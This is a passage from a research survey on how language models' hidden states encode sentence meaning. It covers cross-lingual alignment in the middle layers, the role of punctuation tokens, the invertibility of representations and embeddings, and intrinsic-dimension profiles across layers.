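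The study had five families of 30 prompts: words from three categories, variations on a phrase, analogies, reasoning problems and ambiguous words in context. The index uses only the first family, whose examples are single words such as "cat", "sedan" and "joy". It therefore shows that the vectors for animals, vehicles and emotions form groups, but it doesn't show whether sentences with the same meaning converge. The peaks, at about 75% to 86% of the depth, also come later than the minimum for translations.

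Another weakness of the index is that it depends on scale. If every distance at a layer doubled, the index would double too, even though the arrangement of the words hadn't changed. Random labels don't control for this, because they give a value near zero at any scale, but using a ratio of the two distances would.

The other families give some evidence of how fast the vectors change. In GPT-2, the cosine between a text's vectors in successive layers was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. The direction therefore changes most in the first quarter and least in the middle half. But three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters can't establish a general rule. The caption of the paper's plot for ambiguous words also refers to "mock data", so its numbers need replication.

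### Are the middle layers language-neutral?

Several studies using other methods also find that languages have the most in common in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared hidden states for translated and unrelated sentence pairs, and found that the difference between the two kinds of pair was largest in those layers. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) compared which neurons respond to a text and to its translation, and found that agreement between the two rose with depth and then fell.

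Models can develop this common structure without seeing translations. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on English and Finnish, with paired translations making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training data. In all four, the two languages overlapped heavily in the middle layers when the researchers plotted the mean vectors along their two main directions of variation. The amount of paired data made almost no difference to the final result.

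Anisotropy makes the cosine similarities in these models hard to interpret. The cosine between translations rose sharply in the middle layers, but so did the cosine between unrelated English and Finnish sentences. Translations were still more similar than unrelated sentences, but this was also true in an untrained model, perhaps because names have the same tokens in both languages. A measure based on correlations between the English and Finnish representation spaces gave clearer evidence, reaching about 0.7 in the middle layers, well above its values for the untrained model and for shuffled pairs.

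Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared separate models that were each trained on a single language and shared no parameters or vocabulary. Across 36 language pairs, the CKA between the models' last layers averaged 0.72 for the mean vectors of translated sentences, compared with 0.15 for shuffled ones. CKA was higher for related languages, such as English and German, than for Chinese and Arabic. The match was about equally strong at every depth, but these models had at most 125 million parameters and may have been too small to develop distinct stages.

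Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, challenge the idea that middle layers are language-neutral. They ran 400,000 European Parliament sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French through Llama 3.2 1B and computed a mean vector for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of the sentences were closer to their own language's mean than to another's. A classifier for 200 languages did almost equally well in every layer, with F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.91.

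Both sets of results can be true. Suppose three English sentences have the vectors (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 3), and their translations have the vectors (−5, 0), (−5, 1) and (−5, 3). A classifier could identify the language perfectly from the first coordinate. But each sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both languages, so the nearest neighbours in one language perfectly predict those in the other. The evidence supports the claim that middle layers arrange sentences similarly in different languages, but not the stronger claim that they discard information about which language a sentence is in.

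Martins and Dunn conclude that language remains the main factor organising the space. But their plots show distances to the average vectors of the three languages, so the plots are bound to emphasise differences between languages. High accuracy shows that the language is easy to read from the vectors, but not that it accounts for most of their variation. In Leino and Tiedemann's models, language apparently doesn't account for most of the variation, at least in the middle layers.

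### Meaning, topic or vocabulary

The results so far might only reflect shared names and topics. Two sentences from the same novel often contain the same character's name, which makes them similar in both English and Italian. Two sentences about a sea voyage share a topic and many words in both languages. A model could therefore do well on the translation test without encoding how the words in a sentence combine.

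Shuffling all the translations doesn't rule this out, because it removes matching names and topics along with matching meaning. Shuffling only within each novel would be more informative. If imbalance stayed well below 1, the novel itself would account for part of the original result.

Separate vocabularies don't solve the problem either. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a name has unrelated starting vectors in the English and German models. But CKA compares distances between sentences within each model, and two sentences that share a name can be close in both. The experiment also included the layer of starting vectors, where the mean of a sentence's vectors reflects which words it contains but not how they relate. To the extent that the models already match at that layer, the match can't depend on how the words combine.

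In *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) controlled directly for names in a study of speech models. They made one version of each sentence with general terms such as "the place" instead of names, and another with only the names. If the match depends on meaning, it should hold for the first version and mostly disappear for the second. They also tested whether length is enough by pairing the longest recording with the longest text, the second longest with the second longest, and so on, which found the right sentence less than 1% of the time.

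DeepSeek-V3's first layers do much worse than its middle ones, which is evidence against the simplest version of the vocabulary explanation. If similar words were all that mattered, the two should do about equally well. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found a similar pattern for individual concepts in BLOOM-560M. Neurons in the early layers were highly specific to concepts, probably because of shared word parts, but the neurons for a concept overlapped strongly between languages only in layers 10 to 17. These findings are still compatible with the topic explanation, since a middle layer could resolve ambiguous words and give more weight to the informative ones without representing how they combine.

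For example, Acevedo and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3's vectors for captions with DINOv2's vectors for the corresponding photographs, and the imbalance from captions to images was only about 0.10. Photographs share no vocabulary with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images alone, so the two sets of vectors may share little more than information about the objects and the type of scene.

Controlling for topic requires incorrect translations on the same topic. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) compares exact translations with sentences in the other language about a nearby concept, such as "cold" instead of "warm", and with sentences from a different domain. It also keeps the sentences the same length in tokens. If only the topic mattered, the exact translations would be no closer to the original than the sentences about nearby concepts.

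*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) describes a similar retrieval test, DALI. Each item has a context and several completions, only one of which is correct. The context might be "The plant was dry, so Anna", with the completions "watered it" and "painted it". The model passes if its vector for the context with "watered it" is closer to the vector for that text's translation than to the vector for the translation of the context with "painted it". Both candidates have the same context, so representing the topic doesn't help. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) applied DALI and related measures to every layer and found that alignment with English still peaked in the middle layers. This is the best evidence here that the peak reflects more than topic.

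A vector could pass this test just by encoding that the text mentions watering. None of these controls requires a representation of who did what to whom, and leaving that information out can even raise a model's score on the translation test. If a model gave "The doctor helped the lawyer" and "The lawyer helped the doctor" the same vector, and did the same with their Italian translations, each sentence's nearest neighbour would be its reversal in both languages, so these sentences would get a perfect score. The advantage of the mean over joined tokens is therefore ambiguous, because removing position information helps to match translations but may also remove information about roles.

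Experiments that intervene on hidden states show that models use some of what the languages share. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that using English to change a model's intermediate layers has predictable effects on its output for non-English inputs. Zhou and colleagues rotated hidden states from their English model to fit their German model, then inserted them while the German model completed a factual statement. The German model usually gave the English model's answer, such as a different capital city. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) patched hidden states between prompts that ask for the translation of a single word. The evidence is weaker for longer texts. In *Can you map it to English?*, patches from the English version of an item could correct a model's answer, but so could control patches with a different meaning. The matching patches did make the model more certain.

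## Which token positions hold information about the whole sentence

In the translation test, the average of many tokens did much better than the last token alone, which suggests that a sentence's meaning is spread across its tokens. But in other experiments, a single position, often a punctuation mark, held a lot of information about the sentence.

### How a full stop can collect a sentence

An attention head at the full stop of "The doctor helped the lawyer." can copy information from "doctor". If the full stop's query matches the key of "doctor" with a score of 5 and the keys of the other five tokens with a score of 0, softmax gives "doctor" a weight of 0.97 and each of the others less than 0.01. The head's output is then close to the value vector of "doctor", which the model adds to the hidden state at the full stop. Another head can do the same for "lawyer". A head in a later layer can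 also copy information that an earlier position has collected. For example, the hidden state at "helped" may by then reflect who did the helping.

The vector at "lawyer" can contain information from all five words, but the sentence might still continue, as in "The doctor helped the lawyer's brother". The full stop is the first position whose vector can reflect that the sentence is complete. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats the full stop's hidden state as an encoding of the sentence before it, and reconstructs sentences from it in seven models. Full stops are also convenient to compare because they all start from the same vector, so any difference between two of their hidden states comes from their positions and the text before them.

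### Sentiment and truth at punctuation

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) traced this kind of copying in GPT-2 Small. They used prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which the model should complete with a word like "great". Nine attention heads did most of the copying. Some copied sentiment from "incredible" and "enjoyed" to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Later heads copied it to the last token, partly from "movie" and partly from the two original words.

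A larger model, Pythia-2.8B, used punctuation in the same way. In one set of stories, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and the model has to predict how John feels about an invitation. The researchers replaced the value vectors in the phrases about each person's feelings with vectors from a story where those feelings were reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't shift its attention to other tokens. Replacing the whole phrases, including their commas, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%.

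The researchers added irrelevant text after each preference and compared the effects of replacing the full stops and of replacing the phrases before them. As the added text got longer, the full stops became more important relative to the phrases.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of the full stops divided by effect of the phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
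| 22 | 1.15 |

The pattern also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, then removed the sentiment direction from the hidden states. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% when they removed it at every token, and to 82% when they removed it only at commas. Removing it at commas alone caused nearly half of the full loss, although many of the commas probably did not come at the end of an opinion.

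Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found something similar for factual truth. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a few statements labelled true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Replacements changed the answer in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

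Plotting the full stop's vectors from layer 15 along their two main directions of variation separated true statements from false ones. The last word's vectors worked less well because they sometimes clustered by word. For example, all statements ending in "China" formed one cluster, whether true or false. The tests also included negated statements, which showed that the separation was not just between likely and unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false.

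In layer 12 of the same model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction and their negations along a roughly perpendicular one, so no single direction captured truth there. The two directions lined up only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark also report that the largest LLaMA-2 model's use of punctuation depended more on context.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model would learn to represent truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so distinguishing them from false ones helps a model predict later text. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones.

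The intervention experiments are strong evidence that these models use the information they store at punctuation. But sentiment and truth are each only one attribute of a sentence. A vector that recorded only truth would not distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Sixty-one is larger than fifty", since both are true.

### Reconstructing the earlier text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, asked a broader question: how much of the preceding text can a decoder reconstruct from the vectors at one position? They take a token's hidden states from every layer, combine them with learned weights and pass the result through a small network. This gives one vector, $e_i$. A copy of the original language model then learns to generate the preceding text from $e_i$. The contextualisation score is

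$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before position $i$. A lower score means a better reconstruction. If the copy gave each of the five words before the full stop in "The doctor helped the lawyer." a probability of 0.5, the score would be $5 \log 2 = 3.47$, or 0.69 per token.

On passages from Wikipedia, determiners such as "the" and punctuation had the best scores, and nouns were among the worst. This held in models of different sizes from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use these minor tokens to gather context. This fits Ethayarajh's finding that the vectors for words like "the" vary more with context than almost any others. A noun's vector may also need to hold more information about the noun itself, which would leave less room for context.

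However, the scores are weak evidence about whole sentences. In a decoder, the vector for the second "the" in "The doctor helped the lawyer" can't reflect who received the help, because "lawyer" comes later. The vector can still get an excellent score, because the score covers only the text before that word. The copied language model has also learned which texts are likely, so part of any good score may come from guessing. Comparing the score with that of a copy that received no vector would show how much.

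To test whether minor tokens matter in practice, the researchers deleted them from the input. This table shows the accuracy of two models on MMLU, which consists of exam questions, and BABILong, which hides relevant facts in long texts.

| Text given to the model | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, BABILong | Mistral 7B, MMLU | Mistral 7B, BABILong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.430 | 0.388 | 0.423 | 0.373 |
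| No punctuation | 0.419 | 0.359 | 0.411 | 0.322 |
| No articles | 0.415 | 0.389 | 0.413 | 0.368 |
| No common function words | 0.365 | 0.331 | 0.359 | 0.324 |
| Only deletions GPT-4o judged harmless | 0.403 | 0.360 | 0.392 | 0.312 |

Nearly every deletion lowered accuracy, even when GPT-4o had labeled it as preserving the meaning. But a text without its function words is unlike most training data and harder to parse, which would also lower accuracy. Changing hidden states while leaving the text intact is a better test of what a position contributes.

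### When punctuation is necessary or sufficient

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this for small reasoning problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They first trained GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer "True", "False" or "Unknown". All three then answered at least 93% of new problems correctly.

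The researchers set some hidden states to zero, one layer at a time, and let the model continue. Punctuation was necessary at a layer if accuracy fell sharply when they zeroed the full stops and the question mark, and sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed everything else.

| Model | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was both sufficient and necessary |
|---|---|---|
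| GPT-2 | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | First and last | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark was enough on its own. This may be because it is the last token rather than because it is punctuation. Decoders adapted for classification usually take their answer from the last position, which may already contain much of that answer in late layers. The differences between models may also come partly from their training on these problems, which adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters but used a more limited method for the other two models.

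Setting vectors to zero also puts a model in a state that never normally occurs. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark was sufficient when all other tokens were set to zero, but accuracy fell as the researchers restored more of the ordinary words while leaving the full stops at zero. They suggest that the extra tokens diluted the question mark's signal. These tests therefore don't simply measure where the information is.

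A second experiment used only hidden states that the models had computed. The researchers replaced the hidden state of the full stop after "Dave is nice" with that of the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked, "Is Ben purple?" In GPT-2, this was most likely to produce the new answer at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the new answer appeared about 60% of the time at layer 4, compared with about 20% at other layers. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect. Swapping the hidden states of the sentence's words instead worked best in early layers, and its effect dropped sharply by layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek. This suggests that these two models had copied the relevant information to the full stop by then. The Gemma result shows that not all language models store sentences in this way.

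### Why this doesn't contradict the translation results

Acevedo and colleagues concluded that meaning is spread over many tokens, but they had left out the closing punctuation, so their "last token" was not the final full stop and would often have been an ordinary word. The statements ending in "China" showed that which word comes last can strongly affect distances. In their later study of syntax and meaning, they also tried last-token vectors informally and found similar patterns with a weaker signal.

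The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a decoder that could use any pattern in a vector, however small. Information imbalance compares vectors by ordinary distance, so large differences unrelated to meaning can hide small differences that reflect it. The vector at a full stop could therefore contain enough information to reconstruct the sentence, even if distances between such vectors are a poor guide to which sentences are paraphrases.

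Better results from averaging don't even show that individual tokens lack part of the meaning. Suppose every token's vector is the sum of the same meaning vector $m$ and some unrelated variation $e_i$ due to its own word and position. The average of 20 tokens is

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} h_i = m + \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} e_i$$

If the variations are independent, averaging reduces their variance to a twentieth and leaves $m$ unchanged. The average then gives better neighbours than any single token, although each token holds all of $m$. Joining the vectors end to end would help less, because it keeps every $e_i$ at full size. Acevedo and colleagues found that the methods ranked in this order.

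The example is too simple for a decoder, where earlier tokens can't reflect later words. But it shows that "spread over many tokens" could mean either that each token holds a different part of the meaning or that many tokens hold noisy copies of most of it. Running the translation test on full stops would help show how well a single position can represent a sentence's meaning. The sentences would all have to end in the same punctuation, since a mixture of endings would create similarities unrelated to meaning.

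### Whether two texts can have the same hidden state

A mathematical result seems to settle the matter in favour of the last position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, a decoder gives any two different texts different vectors at their last tokens. In symbols, with $r(s)$ as the last token's final hidden state for text $s$:

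$$s \neq s' \implies r(s) \neq r(s')$$

The proof has three steps:

1. For two given texts, the squared distance between their vectors is a smooth function of the model's parameters. It belongs to a class of functions (the real-analytic ones) that are either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random choice of parameters has no chance of hitting it.
2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the two texts. If the texts first differ at an earlier word, one attention head can copy that word into the last position, as in the example with "doctor".
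3. Training starts from random parameters, and a finite number of ordinary training steps has no chance of moving them into the thin set.

The researchers also compared every pair of last-token vectors from 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two vectors that were identical. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

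The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no identical vectors in Llama 3 and Qwen models when rounding hidden states to 8 bits per number, but found a few at 4 bits. Texts that were hard to tell apart became harder to separate as they grew longer.

A text can be hard to recover from its vector even if that vector is unique. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm uses the hidden states at all positions, working from left to right and trying possible tokens until one produces the observed vector. It exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2, but the researchers left recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) also used every position and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts. Most of the errors were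 at common function words, whose starting vectors have many close neighbours. Such a word can be hard to identify from the vector at its own position, even if that vector is useful for recovering the text before it.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find information, it is not because the information is missing. This is correct in principle, but it makes the presence of information much less interesting. Their theorem covers models with random parameters, so even an untrained network gives each sentence its own vector. Having a unique vector for each sentence therefore can't be evidence that a model represents meaning.

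### A code number for every sentence

Suppose someone lists all English sentences up to a certain length and gives each a number. Anyone with the list can recover a sentence exactly from its number, but sentences with close numbers may have unrelated meanings, depending on how the numbers were assigned.

| Numbering | The doctor helped the lawyer | The lawyer was helped by the doctor | The lawyer helped the doctor |
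|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 5,102 | 88,417 | 5,103 |
| Meaning only | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Meaning, then wording | 7,001 | 7,002 | 12,001 |

The arbitrary numbers identify each sentence but place the first one next to its reversal and far from its paraphrase. The second numbering puts paraphrases together, but nobody could recover the exact wording from it. The third puts paraphrases together and also lets a reader recover the exact wording. Rounding its numbers to the nearest thousand removes only the information about wording and keeps the meaning.

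The trained decoder in *LLM-Microscope* works on new text, which it couldn't do if each sentence were assigned an arbitrary vector. The vectors must therefore follow some system, but that system could be as simple as encoding each word in turn. Such a code would be easy to learn but wouldn't give paraphrases similar vectors.

### Recovering text from sentence vectors

Experiments suggest that encoders trained to give similar texts similar vectors produce vectors that resemble the third numbering. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) used a method called Vec2Text to try to recover each text from a single vector. One model guesses the text from the vector. The encoder then computes the guess's vector, and a second model uses the difference between the two vectors to correct the guess. For a sentence about the painter Nabo Gass, the first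 guess had the right name but the wrong birthplace and date of birth, and the fourth was exact.

The first guess was almost never exactly right. With up to 50 rounds of correction and a search over several candidates, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from vectors of 768 numbers. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the test and got 94%. Longer texts were much harder to recover. With an OpenAI encoder, both studies recovered only about 8% of texts of around 81 tokens. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested a newer OpenAI encoder on instructions of 60 to 80 characters. With at most five rounds of correction and no search over several candidates, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of those about health.

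Other methods recover a sentence's gist more easily than its wording. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025) confirmed for several encoders that a decoder can generate coherent sentences similar to the originals. Seputis and colleagues showed that text can be recovered even when it isn't meaningful. Vec2Text recovered 36% of weak passwords, such as "josue12", and 4% of strong ones.

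Reconstructing a text's wording from its vector seems to depend on finer details of the vector than measuring its similarity to other texts does. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to the vectors, the score for finding relevant documents barely changed, from 0.302 to 0.296, but the overlap between the reconstructions and the original wording fell from 80 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. Seputis and colleagues got a similar result by rounding each number in the vectors to 8 bits. In one collection of documents, the overlap fell from 63 to 21, while the search score went from 0.246 to 0.245.

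The reconstruction models were trained on vectors without noise, so models trained on noisy vectors might recover more. The search scores are also a weak test of meaning, because a document can be relevant just by being on the right topic. The information left after adding noise may therefore be enough to find texts about doctors and lawyers but not to tell who helped whom.

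## Intrinsic dimension and the dispute over where meaning appears

Another way to look for the layers that encode meaning is to measure the shape of the cloud that many hidden states form. The main measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. A hidden state may contain 4,096 numbers, but if all the hidden states lie close to a curved surface, two coordinates are enough to locate each one on it.

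Two studies that tracked intrinsic dimension through the layers reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. In one, meaning was clearest in layers where the dimension was low, while in the other, models first extracted meaning in layers where the dimension was high.

### Estimating dimension from neighbours

A common estimator is TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. It needs only two distances for each point: $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest. Suppose the points in the area have an even density in $d$ dimensions. The nearest neighbour could then be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$, and the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power $d$, so

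$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}$$

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In ten dimensions, this is true of only about one point in a thousand. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension. For $N$ points, the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely is

$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}\right)}$$

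Three points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.05 have logarithms of 0.095, 0.182 and 0.049, which add up to 0.326. The estimated dimension is 3 divided by 0.326, or about 9.2. Three points are far too few for a reliable estimate, and real studies use thousands.

The result also depends on scale. A sheet of rough paper is nearly flat from a distance, but its fibres stick out in three dimensions. In the same way, noise in the vectors usually raises the estimate when the neighbours are very close, while curvature and uneven density distort it when they are far away. GRIDE, a more general version of TwoNN, compares the distance to neighbour number $2k$ with the distance to neighbour number $k$. A ball that reaches the first of these contains about twice as many points as a ball that reaches the second, which gives the rough rule

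$$\left(\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}\right)^d \approx 2$$

If the 64th neighbour is typically 3.5% further away than the 32nd, the dimension is about 20. Researchers try several values of $k$ and choose one from a range where the estimate hardly changes. With $k = 1$, GRIDE is the same as TwoNN.

The points in the cloud can be whole sequences or single tokens. A cloud of sequences has one point per text, so "The doctor helped the lawyer" would be one vector among thousands from other sentences. A cloud of tokens comes from a single text, and the same sentence would contribute five points to it. In both cases, intrinsic dimension is a property of the set of vectors rather than of any one vector. It can't show what a particular sentence means, so researchers have to combine it with other tests.

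### Proteins and images

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied two families of transformers in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. ESM-2 reads proteins as strings of amino acids and was trained to predict hidden ones. iGPT reads images as strings of coloured pixels and was trained to predict the next pixel. The researchers averaged the token vectors for each protein or image at every layer, so each point they analysed represents a whole sequence.

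In ESM-2, the intrinsic dimension rose sharply in roughly the first third of the network. It peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to between 5 and 7 in all three, stayed there for more than half the layers and rose again at the end. In iGPT, the dimension peaked at about 25, 28 and 32, again increasing with model size. The two larger iGPT models then had a minimum of about 22 at around 40% of the depth, followed by a second, shallower peak.

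To find out what these layers encode, Valeriani and colleagues tested whether they place remote homologs near each other. Remote homologs are proteins with a common ancestor and a similar structure but very different amino-acid sequences, so they are roughly comparable to paraphrases. At each layer, the researchers calculated what share of a protein's ten nearest neighbours were its remote homologs, excluding closer relatives. This share grew steadily during the peak, reached about 0.8 on the plateau and fell to 0.4 in the last layer. With another protein model, searching for related proteins in a plateau layer instead of the last one improved accuracy by about 6%.

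The image models showed a weaker version of the pattern. The share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class was highest at about 40% of the depth, where it reached 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 in the three models. With 300 classes, chance would give about 0.003. The 40% depth matches the best depth that Acevedo and colleagues found for iGPT (ImageGPT).

In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, the early peak in intrinsic dimension was already there after 10,000 training steps, when the later layers still looked much like those of an untrained model. The dimension of those later layers dropped substantially between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. In the largest iGPT model, the early peak also came first, and the second peak appeared late in training.

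The paper's evidence about text is preliminary because it covers only one model and one attribute, sentiment. The researchers ran sentences from film reviews through Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and found a more complicated profile, with three peaks and two minima. Neighbouring sentences most often had the same sentiment, positive or negative, at the first minimum, about 30% of the way through the model. This matches the pattern for proteins and images.

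### Five language models

Cheng and colleagues ran a much larger study of text, using OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each. From each of three text collections, they took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens and represented each sequence by its last token's hidden state. The sequences could start and stop anywhere, so many of the vectors represented fragments rather than complete sentences.

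In four of the models, the dimension began to peak around layer 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the researchers shuffled the words of the collections before cutting them into sequences, the dimension stayed low in every layer. The dimension also grew during Pythia's training. The peak therefore depends on what a model has learned and on the text being coherent.

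To relate the peak to meaning, Cheng and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of their probes. Accuracy on surface properties, such as sentence length or whether a sentence contained a given word, fell before or during the peak. In three other tasks, the probe had to detect two swapped words, two clauses in an implausible order, or a noun or verb replaced by a random one ("The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility"). Accuracy on these tasks approached its maximum during the peak and then mostly stayed there. Linear probes for sentiment and toxicity behaved the same way.

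With random labels, the probes' accuracy was at chance, so they weren't simply memorising. But none of the tasks requires identifying who did what to whom, and a probe could detect a random word from its poor fit with the topic. The researchers also left out five tasks from the same collection, three because accuracy was near its maximum in all layers and two because the results were hard to interpret.

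Different models' representations were most alike around their peaks in intrinsic dimension. The nearest neighbours in one model's peak layers predicted those in another's well, as measured by information imbalance. The relationship was sometimes asymmetric, in that Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted other models better than those models predicted them.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the peaks with average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token. Lower surprisal means better prediction. Models with higher peaks tended to predict better, with a correlation of −0.46, but this could easily be chance ($p = 0.09$). Models whose peaks began earlier also tended to predict better, with a correlation of 0.65 between onset and surprisal ($p = 0.01$). Both correlations use 15 points, one for each combination of five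 models and three collections. Points from the same model are not independent, so the evidence for even the second correlation is weaker than its $p$-value suggests.

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, found the same kind of peak in three more models. They also compared sentences with nearly the same words but different structures. One pair was "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting…" and the same sentence with "that" in place of each "and", which nests each clause inside the one before. In all six models, the nested sentences eventually had a higher intrinsic dimension, and the difference usually emerged at or just before the peak for ordinary text.

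Another comparison shows how much such results depend on the last token. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people to process than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", and sentences of the first kind had a higher dimension up to the peak. Past the peak, the difference disappeared, and in four of the six models it reversed. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this happens because only the easier sentence ends inside a nested clause.

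### Comparisons with the brain

If the peak marks the layers that encode the most about a text's meaning, those layers might also best predict how the brain responds to language. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, tested this on brain scans of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. For each layer of four models, they trained a linear map to predict the activity in each small region of the brain from the layer's hidden states.

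Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.96 across the layers of each model. In OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, layer 17 predicted brain activity best, and from that layer on, the next token became much easier to read from the hidden states. The researchers therefore divide processing into two phases, in which the model first builds a rich description of its input and then turns it into a prediction. In Pythia, dimension and brain prediction both peaked at layer 13, but only after enough training, so the match isn't just a result of the layer's position.

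As with the entropy that Skean and colleagues measured, a correlation across layers is weak evidence of causation. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) tried to separate the possible causes in a follow-up, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, which added speech models and recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people. When they used both dimension and surprisal to explain how well each layer predicted the brain scans, dimension had a clear effect and surprisal had none. With the electrodes, both had an effect, but dimension's was about four times as large. In two of the nine models, however, the link between dimension and the brain scans was too weak to distinguish from chance.

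In one experiment, fine-tuning models to predict brain activity increased both the dimension of their representations and the semantic content that probes could find. This is better evidence than a correlation across layers because it involves an intervention. However, the training changed the whole representation, so it doesn't show that a higher dimension causes a layer to encode more meaning. The brain recordings also don't show which aspects of meaning matter, since a vector that tracks the topic of a story could also help to predict them.

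### The tokens of a single text

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, instead estimated the dimension of each text's token vectors separately, using 2,244 texts cut to 1,024 tokens each. Their paper groups the work of Valeriani and colleagues with studies of last-token vectors, but Valeriani and colleagues used protein and image vectors that were averages over whole sequences.

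The dimension of a token cloud also peaked in the early to middle layers, but it responded to shuffling in the opposite way.

| | One point per sequence | One point per token of a single text |
|---|---|---|
| Typical dimension | Around 40 | Around 10 |
| Effect of shuffling the words | Lowers the peak | Raises the peak |
| Correlation with surprisal | −0.46 across models and text collections | 0.69 to 0.73 across texts in OPT |

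Shuffling may have opposite effects because the two clouds reflect different kinds of variation. The tokens of a coherent text share a subject, which limits how their vectors can vary, and shuffling removes that limit. Across many sequences, much of the variation comes from what a model infers about each one, and it can infer little from shuffled text. The correlations with surprisal aren't directly comparable either, since the negative one is across models that differ in how well they predict, while the positive ones are across texts that differ in how hard they are for one model to predict.

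Viswanathan and colleagues also replaced some of the words in a text with random ones. The dimension rose when as few as 10% of the words were replaced, and levelled off once around 40% to 60% were. The dimension therefore changes with how well the words of a text fit together, but many different texts can have the same dimension.

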